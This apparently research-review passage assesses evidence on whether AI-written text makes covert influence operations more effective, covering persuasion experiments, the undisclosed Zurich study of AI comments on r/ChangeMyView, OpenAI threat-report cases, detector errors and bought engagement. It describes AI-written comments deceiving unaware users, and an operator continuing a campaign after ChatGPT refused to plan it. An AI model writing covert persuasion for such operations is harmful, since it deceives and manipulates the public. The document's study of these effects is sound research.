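Every team included a person, so the experiment does not test fully automated adverts. No one wrote adverts alone, so it also can't show how much the AI added to one person's work. Both kinds of team could generate images with AI, so even the human-human adverts may include AI-generated images.

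Showing the adverts on X also weakened the randomisation. X's software decides which users see an advert, partly by predicting who will click, so two adverts can reach different kinds of people even with the same budget. Ju and Aral gave each campaign its own set of postal areas and adjusted for spending, but they acknowledge that their results depend on how X distributes adverts. This dependence is realistic for a paid influence campaign, whose adverts would go through the same system.

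### The undisclosed test on Reddit

The experiment most like an influence operation was also the most controversial. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts on r/ChangeMyView to post AI-written comments, in competition with ordinary users. Nobody in the community knew about the experiment. r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful comment a "delta".

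*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its experiment, describes randomly assigning each new post to one of three kinds of AI comment. A generic comment used only the post itself. A personalised one also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For every comment, software chose the best of 16 drafts and a researcher checked it before it went online.

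| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These figures come from people who were neither paid nor aware of being observed. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. The Decoder reports that they posted 1,783 comments, or nearly six points per comment. The summary does not give a comparable figure for comments written by people, so it is unclear whether this is high.

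The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study because posts were not randomly assigned to receive an AI comment or a human one. The 3 per cent figure for people is an average across all direct replies to an opinion, including hasty one-line objections. The AI comments were each chosen from 16 candidates, had passed a human check, and appeared only on posts that a model could answer without recent news. A fair test would have had people write careful replies to a random share of the same posts. The researchers did compare the AI with individual users, and the generic and personalised versions outperformed at least 96 per cent of the community's experts. Careless human comments are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but this comparison does not replace a randomised human group.

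The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates are too high.

The comparisons between the three kinds of AI comment are more reliable, because the kind of comment was assigned at random. Personalisation made no detectable difference, which is consistent with its small effect in the British conversations. Training on successful comments roughly halved the success rate. Training models to copy persuasive conversations had not helped in the British experiments either.

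Many people objected to how the team obtained these results. Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, an ethics professor, said that participants had not received adequate information or given explicit consent, according to the University of Lucerne's *Secret ‘AI’ experiment* (2025). The community's moderators filed a complaint with the University of Zurich and asked for an apology. They also argued, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, that the team had switched to personalised comments without another ethics review, and that OpenAI had studied the same question on a simulated copy of the forum without deceiving anyone.

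The researchers admitted breaking the community's rules but argued that the danger of AI persuasion justified the study. The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). All the accounts are now suspended. The team decided not to publish the paper, so its results have not been peer reviewed, and the summary is too short for other researchers to check the analysis.

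The dispute helps explain why there are so few field experiments on covert posting. Researchers must either tell people about the experiment, which changes how they read, or deceive them without their consent. Ju and Aral avoided this problem because they studied adverts, which everyone can recognise as adverts, whereas a persona account works only if its readers don't know what it is.

### From a survey to a social media feed

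In all of these experiments except the adverts and the Reddit test, the researchers guaranteed an audience by paying people to read a text or hold a conversation. Goldstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished the survey in under three minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a short writing test. These rules are sensible for measuring how a text affects people who read it, but they remove the inattentive readers who make up much of a real audience.

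In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on the effect per reader and too little on the number of readers. As a rough illustration, suppose that a fake account's post gets 300 views, about as many as a typical tweet from the Iranian operation STORM-2035, and that one viewer in ten reads it properly. At the rates in the GPT-3 experiment, human-written propaganda would win over about seven of those 30 readers and the AI version about six. An article in a newspaper with 30,000 attentive readers would, at the same rates, win over thousands whether a person or an AI wrote it.

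Participants in the experiments also read or heard only one side of an argument, with nothing else on the screen to distract them. In the Twitter feeds of 2016, by contrast, posts from news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still see little political news as AI spreads, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

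In some ways, the experiments may understate the effect of a real operation. Most participants saw only one message or had one conversation on an issue, while a real campaign can repeat its story for months through accounts that seem unconnected. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates could be too low for this reason. Trust could also add to the effect, because the partners in the chat experiments were strangers, while the MEK network used Claude to talk to people who thought they were hearing from an activist they knew. No experiment described here tested repetition over months or the use of a stolen identity.

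*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, and tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. It calculated a cost of $48 to $74 with an LLM, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving of 26 to 52 per cent is much smaller than the saving on text alone, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people. The paper concludes that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat, because it is hard to bring large numbers of voters into conversations with them, but that the risk will grow as more people use them.

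## Why effects are hard to credit to automation

Ju and Aral could compare adverts from two kinds of team because they paid to show both on the same platform. Nobody has two versions of the same covert campaign, one written with an LLM and one without. Investigators who expose an operation that used an LLM can count reactions to its posts, but they can't observe how the same campaign would have done if people had written it.

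An LLM's effect on a campaign's engagement is the engagement the campaign gets with AI text minus what it would have got with human text, given the same message, accounts, timing and spending. Anyone who says that an LLM raised or lowered engagement is relying on an estimate of what human text would have got, even if they don't state it.

Operators differ in what they would have done without an LLM. The French agency with 70 news sites would probably have published nothing in most of its 20 languages, so its results in those languages should be compared with no campaign at all. A well-staffed operation might have carried on. In October 2025, according to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress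 report on what was clearly the same campaign, and investigators found one of the campaign's hashtags in small numbers on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal, but it is unknown whether people or another model took over the planning.

### More posts or better posts

An LLM can change engagement by changing what each post says or by changing how many posts there are. Suppose people would have published *n* posts with an average of *h* reactions each, and that with an LLM the operation publishes *m* posts with an average of *a*. The difference in total engagement is

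*ma* − *nh* = *n*(*a* − *h*) + (*m* − *n*)*a*

The wording effect, *n*(*a* − *h*), is the change in reactions from having an LLM write the same number of posts. The volume effect, (*m* − *n*)*a*, is the number of reactions that the extra posts bring in.

Suppose people would have written 100 posts that got 10 reactions each. An LLM raises output 2.4 times, as happened at DCWeekly, but its posts get only 8 reactions each. The wording effect is a loss of 200 reactions (2 on each of the original 100 posts), and the volume effect is a gain of 1,120 (8 on each of the 140 extra posts). The operation gains 920 reactions overall, even though readers like the text less. An experiment that compares one AI text with one human text would measure only the loss.

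This assumes that the extra posts do as well as the others. If the same followers see all of them and have limited attention, the average might drop to 4.2 reactions per post, leaving the total almost unchanged at 1,008. A researcher using the formula would then attribute the drop to wording, even if readers liked each text as much as before. To separate the effects of wording and volume, the researcher has to compare AI and human text at equal volume, then vary the volume on its own.

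The randomised experiments mostly found small differences between AI and human text when each reader saw a single message. If that also holds on social media, cheap text will matter mainly because it lets operations post more, and those experiments did not test the effect of volume. More text can also come with a worse reception. On the discussion site that Møller and colleagues built, most of the AI tools got people to write more but lowered other participants' ratings of the replies.

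### Six tweets from one prompt

Fish Food, the operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, comes closer than most cases to a controlled comparison. OpenAI found that an operator had generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and that six X accounts had each posted one of them. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827.

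The larger account therefore had at least 725 times as many followers, and its tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views. The same model wrote both tweets in response to the same request, so neither the model nor the request can explain the gap in views. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts were a likelier explanation than the use of AI. Follower counts surely explain most of the gap, because an account's followers are the people most likely to see its posts.

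Follower counts may not explain the whole difference in views. The large account got roughly one view for every four followers, while the small one got one for every 15. Reposts, timing, X's recommendations or bought views could account for the rest. The tweets also differed in wording, and the operator may have given the best one to the biggest account.

Fish Food can't show whether AI text did better than, worse than or as well as human text would have, because an AI wrote all six tweets. A person's tweet from the large account might have had 75,000 views or 300,000, and either figure would fit the evidence. OpenAI says in its summary of its cases that AI content alone does not appear to have been the decisive factor. The Fish Food tweets support this only in the sense that AI text did not guarantee an audience.

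It may be more useful to compare ChatGPT posts with other posts from the same account, since these accounts sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not generated. This would hold the followers constant, but researchers would still need to find out who or what wrote the other material, because it could have come from another company's model.

OpenAI rated Fish Food at the top end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and many of the other accounts had tens of thousands of followers. These existing audiences probably explain the rating better than the use of ChatGPT does.

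### How detector mistakes shrink a gap

Comparing many accounts gets around the lack of human posts in a case like Fish Food, but it usually requires a detector to sort the posts. The detector mistakenly puts some human posts in the AI group and some AI posts in the human group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

The size of this bias depends on two proportions. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged posts that an AI really wrote. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged posts that a person really wrote. If AI posts average *a* reactions and human posts average *h*, the two groups average

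flagged: PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *h*

unflagged: (1 − NPV) × *a* + NPV × *h*

Subtracting the unflagged average from the flagged one gives

observed gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*a* − *h*)

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, a study of what happens when researchers use AI-generated labels in statistics, Farahat (2026) expresses the same result using the share of posts wrongly placed in each group, and credits it to Aigner (1973). The result holds if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to engagement, meaning that wrongly flagged human posts get as many reactions on average as other human posts, and missed AI posts get as many as other AI posts.

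If an AI wrote 500 of 10,000 posts, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity would catch 450 and miss 50. If it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 9,500 human posts, it would add 475 false positives. Only 450 of the 925 flagged posts would then be AI-written, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.486. People would have written 9,025 of the 9,075 unflagged posts, a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.994. The observed gap in average likes between flagged and unflagged posts would be about 48 per cent of the true gap between AI and human posts, so a real difference of 20 likes would look like a difference of fewer than 10.

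The table shows how the result changes with the share of AI posts and the false positive rate, with sensitivity held at 90 per cent.

| AI share of posts | Human posts wrongly flagged | PPV | NPV | Share of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% | 99.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 99.4% | 48% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

The bias is worst where AI text is rare, because even a detector with a small error rate can mislabel so many human posts as AI that they outnumber the real AI posts. Finding no difference there is weak evidence unless the detector very rarely mislabels human posts. La Cava and colleagues, who usually found no consistent difference on Reddit, guarded against this by counting only comments that their detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be AI.

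Detector errors probably biased the Medium comparison only a little. Sun and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged less than 2 per cent of human posts as AI. If it also caught 90 per cent of AI articles, and AI wrote a fifth of all articles, the measured gap in likes would be about 90 per cent of the true gap. Random detector errors therefore can't explain why AI articles got fewer likes, because they would have made the gap look slightly smaller.

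### Mistakes that are related to engagement

Random mistakes can only shrink a gap. Mistakes that depend on how popular a post is can also widen the gap or reverse it.

Farahat demonstrates this with 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts that a language model had sorted into remote and on-site. The model missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs. It tended to miss those that mentioned remote work once in a long advert, and long adverts were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the pay gap between remote and on-site jobs looked nearly 40 per cent smaller than it was. About two thirds of this bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. Among the jobs most likely to be remote, remote jobs paid about 5 per cent more according to the employers' own labels, but almost 4 per cent less according to the model's.

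Detection errors could similarly make AI text look less popular than it is. An operator who edits drafts carefully is harder to detect and may also be better at attracting readers. The detector would then catch mainly the careless posts, which attract fewer readers.

Detectors can also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test in which one detector flagged nearly 98 per cent of English essays by Chinese students as AI-written. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector was more likely to flag Reddit posts from communities centred on autism than posts from elsewhere. If wrongly flagged writers have smaller audiences, their posts will lower the average engagement of the "AI" group. Newer detectors may make fewer errors, but a low overall error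 rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors are random.

A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to its size. Even a study of a million posts can give a very precise but wrong estimate. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the LinkedIn data, the uncorrected 95 per cent interval missed the true value every time.

Farahat's remedy is to have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged items without seeing the outcome. This works for job adverts, where a careful reader can find out whether a job is remote, but it works badly for AI text because readers often can't tell who wrote a post, as Williams and colleagues found. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) instead uses labelled benchmarks and web pages from before capable LLMs existed to estimate error rates separately for English and other languages and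 for texts of different lengths. This is a good way to estimate how much AI text there is, but it can't measure how often a detector misses a propagandist's edited drafts unless the benchmarks include similar material.

### When people and models share the writing

Dividing posts into AI and human is a simplification. An operator may write a post in Russian and have an LLM translate it, or have an LLM write a draft and then replace half of it. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, detectors do poorly on short passages, on texts that alternate between human and AI writing, and on AI sentences that someone has edited.

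Mixed drafting also changes what a comparison of AI and human posts measures. If a skilled editor improves every AI draft, high engagement may be due to the editor. If the "human" posts have been through an LLM for grammar, the measured difference between the groups will be too small. An operator deciding whether to buy an LLM subscription needs to compare two complete ways of working, including the editing, while a researcher who wants to know whether readers prefer AI wording needs to keep the editing the same in both groups.

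### Bought reactions and ranked feeds

Likes and views are cheap to buy, so their counts may reflect an operator's spending. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested this market for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Between September and November 2025, they bought likes, comments, shares and views for posts they had created on seven platforms. Ten euros bought 156,000 fake views on X. The most-seen Fish Food tweet had about that many views. There is no evidence that anyone bought them, but the public view count isn't enough to rule that out.

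If operators who use LLMs also buy more engagement, researchers can mistake the effect of the purchases for an effect of AI writing. Results also depend on when researchers count engagement, because fake engagement disappears at different rates on different platforms. Four weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ordered fake engagement, 43 per cent of it was still online on X, 79 per cent on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky.

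The same team bought equal amounts of fake engagement for AI-generated and manually created posts. Delivery was faster for the AI posts on X and Instagram, and faster for the manual ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. These speeds don't measure readers' preferences, because the engagement came from the sellers' bots.

A campaign that uses AI can also fake its view counts. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to raise the view counts of false posts before the US midterms. The posts included AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats. The view counts on these clips therefore don't show how many people an AI video can attract.

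Ranking algorithms add another difficulty because they can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in reach. Suppose a platform shows two posts to 1,000 people each, and 10 people like one while 12 like the other. The platform then shows the less popular post to another 5,000 people and the more popular one to another 10,000. If the rates stay the same, the posts end up with 60 and 132 likes. The more popular post has 2.2 times as many likes, although readers were only 1.2 times as likely to like it.

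Likes per view and total likes are both valid, but they measure different things. Dividing likes by views recovers the 1.2 but leaves out the extra reach that resulted from the better wording. Total likes include that reach, along with everything else that affects distribution, such as the account's followers and past success.

### Who adopts AI first

Operators choose whether to use an LLM, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that affect engagement. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US political office from 2023 to 2025. Incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less AI content than challengers'. Challengers tend to be less well known and to have less money, so a simple comparison of the candidates' posts would make AI text look unpopular even if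 voters didn't care whether AI wrote it.

These were open campaigns, and covert operations may follow the opposite pattern. The Chinese programme that targeted Takaichi was large and well staffed, and Rybar already had a big following. If well-funded operators adopt AI first, their engagement will partly reflect their money, staff and contacts. But the Bangladeshi operator worked alone, and the exposed cases are not a representative enough sample to show which pattern is more common.

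Adjusting for follower counts removes only some of the differences between accounts. Of two accounts with 10,000 followers each, one may belong to a state broadcaster's staff and the other to a student, and their chances of getting a story into a newspaper are very different. Comparing one operator before and after it adopts an LLM removes fixed differences like this, but other things can change at the same time. DCWeekly's operators switched to new sources when they began using AI, so even a full record of the site's traffic would not have isolated the LLM's effect.

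### Automated posting without AI writing

"Automation" can refer to software that writes posts or to software that publishes them. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation known for copying the websites of real newspapers, launched a new wave in October 2026 that relied heavily on automated publishing and needed almost no writing. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), an investigation by Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, describes how the campaign targeted the US midterms, Israel's election and the 2027 French presidential race.

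More than 50 fake personas on X published short posts in three waves between 7 and 9 October. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted these posts, without adding text, beneath popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. They produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts, or up to 3,000 for each persona's post. About 38,000 were still visible by 10 October, after X suspended accounts. Alethea found that the personas' posts drew little authentic engagement.

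Those 150,000 quote-posts contained no text for an LLM to write. One person working at the midpoint of Musser's range could have written 50 short posts in under three and a half hours. Free text would therefore have saved this campaign very little, and its volume came from software and a supply of accounts that existed before LLMs did. Anyone who called Doppelgänger an "AI operation" because of its scale, or because one of its images was AI-generated, would be crediting the wrong technology.

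The wave also suggests that volume alone doesn't win an audience, though this is weak evidence about AI writing. Repeating 50 posts thousands of times differs from publishing thousands of original ones, which readers might take for separate opinions. X removed most of the quote-posts within days, which partly explains the low engagement.

Comparing operations that automated different parts of the work can't separate the effects either, because they also differ in country, topic and platform.

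### How operations run by people performed

Propaganda written by people often gets little engagement, so low engagement with AI-written propaganda is not necessarily a failure of AI. Twitter's counts for 2016 suggest that posts written by people at Russia's Internet Research Agency got about one reaction for every 200 views. A typical tweet from the Iranian operation STORM-2035, which used ChatGPT, had 150 to 350 views and no reactions. At the Russian rate it would have had one or two at most, so its result is hardly distinguishable from that of the human-written posts.

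The same applies to effects on opinion. Eady and colleagues estimate that about 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the 2016 election. But 10 per cent of users received 98 per cent of the exposures, and the study detected no effect on attitudes or votes.

Finding no effect doesn't prove there is none, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect their data could exclude. For 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. They cite experiments on targeted issue adverts that found effects of about 0.01 standard deviations, and their own study could easily have missed an effect that small.

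The estimates mainly describe the strong Republicans who received most of the posts, and a campaign that reached undecided voters might have had more effect. The study also can't detect indirect effects, such as news of Russian interference reducing trust in elections.

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, first in October 2017 and again in November. Interacting with the agency's accounts, for example by following them or liking their posts, had no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including views of the other party and the number of political accounts people followed.

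The main analysis included only 44 people who first interacted with the accounts between the surveys, and 1,106 who did not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would miss small effects and some moderate ones. A second analysis, covering February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. It also found no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves on a five-point liberal-to-conservative scale.

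Bail and colleagues also studied the agency after its peak. Twitter had suspended many of the accounts in early 2017, which cut the number active each day from about 300 to 100. The sample had no independents, who may be easier to persuade. The people most likely to interact with the accounts already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side. Interactions with the accounts made up 0.1 per cent of these people's likes, mentions and retweets.

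Neither study covered a campaign that used an LLM, so they can't show what automation adds. They do show that operations of this kind normally have no measurable persuasive effect. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of campaigns, but still treats whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion as an open question.

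### Designs that could measure the effect

The most direct test would be a covert campaign whose posts are randomly assigned to human or AI writers. Bail and colleagues note that a field experiment sending out troll-style messages might be the most valid design but would be highly unethical. For legal and ethical reasons, Eady and colleagues also rule out randomly assigning foreign propaganda to voters during an election. The reaction to the University of Zurich's test on Reddit suggests that few universities would approve a covert experiment like this.

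An experiment could get fairly close. Social media users would agree to see experimental posts in their feeds without knowing which ones they were, and would get a full explanation afterwards. People and an LLM would write posts to the same brief, and software would randomly choose which version each participant saw under the same account name and follower count. For each kind of writer, some participants would see three posts a week and others ten, to separate the effect of wording from that of volume. The researchers would need to record each time a post appeared on a participant's screen, how long it stayed there and whether the participant reacted. A browser extension could collect this data on a computer, but the platform would have to supply it for its phone app.

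Such an experiment would have to be large. If people react to one view in 200, detecting a 20 per cent difference between AI and human posts would take about 86,000 views of each kind of post, at the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance. The real number would be higher, because this calculation treats every view as independent, and views of the same post or by the same person are not. A handful of tweets with a few hundred views each is too small a sample to detect a difference of this size.

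Researchers could also study real operations without a detector by linking AI companies' records of what their models wrote for banned operators with platforms' records of how many people saw each post. Within each account, they could compare posts that match the AI company's records with other posts on the same topic from the same week. They would need the account's full history, including deleted posts, and view counts split by source (followers, recommendations or adverts). They would also need the platform's list of fake accounts to remove bought engagement. This would be weaker than an experiment because operators choose which posts to write with the LLM, but it would control for differences in following between accounts and avoid most detector errors.

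A third approach is to study interruptions. When an AI company bans an operator or has an outage, the operator loses the LLM at a time it did not choose. If its engagement then falls relative to similar operations that kept access, the LLM was probably contributing. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* uses a similar interruption, since Russian holidays reduce trolling for reasons unrelated to American news. Applying this approach to AI would require the exact time of each ban or outage, daily post and view counts for both groups of operations, and evidence of whether the operators switched to another model. The campaign against Takaichi shows why switching matters. If an operator replaces ChatGPT with an open-weight model within a day, unchanged engagement doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

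Platforms could isolate the effect of ranking by showing a random sample of users a set of posts in random order, rather than by predicted popularity, and comparing reactions with those in the normal feed. Only the platform can run this test, and it would have to publish views and reactions for both feeds. For posts whose authorship is known, the comparison would show how much of any advantage or disadvantage for AI text comes from readers and how much from the algorithm.

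Lack of access to data is the main obstacle to all of these designs except the browser experiment. Bail and colleagues could identify the Russian accounts only because Twitter gave them non-public data, and the retweets were still missing because Twitter had deleted them along with the original posts. Of the platforms that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues assessed, only TikTok published detailed reports on covert operations. X, which hosted most of the persona accounts in the cases described here, released no update on its enforcement during the study. When a platform removes a network like Doppelgänger without keeping a copy for researchers, it also removes the view counts and reposts that these comparisons require.
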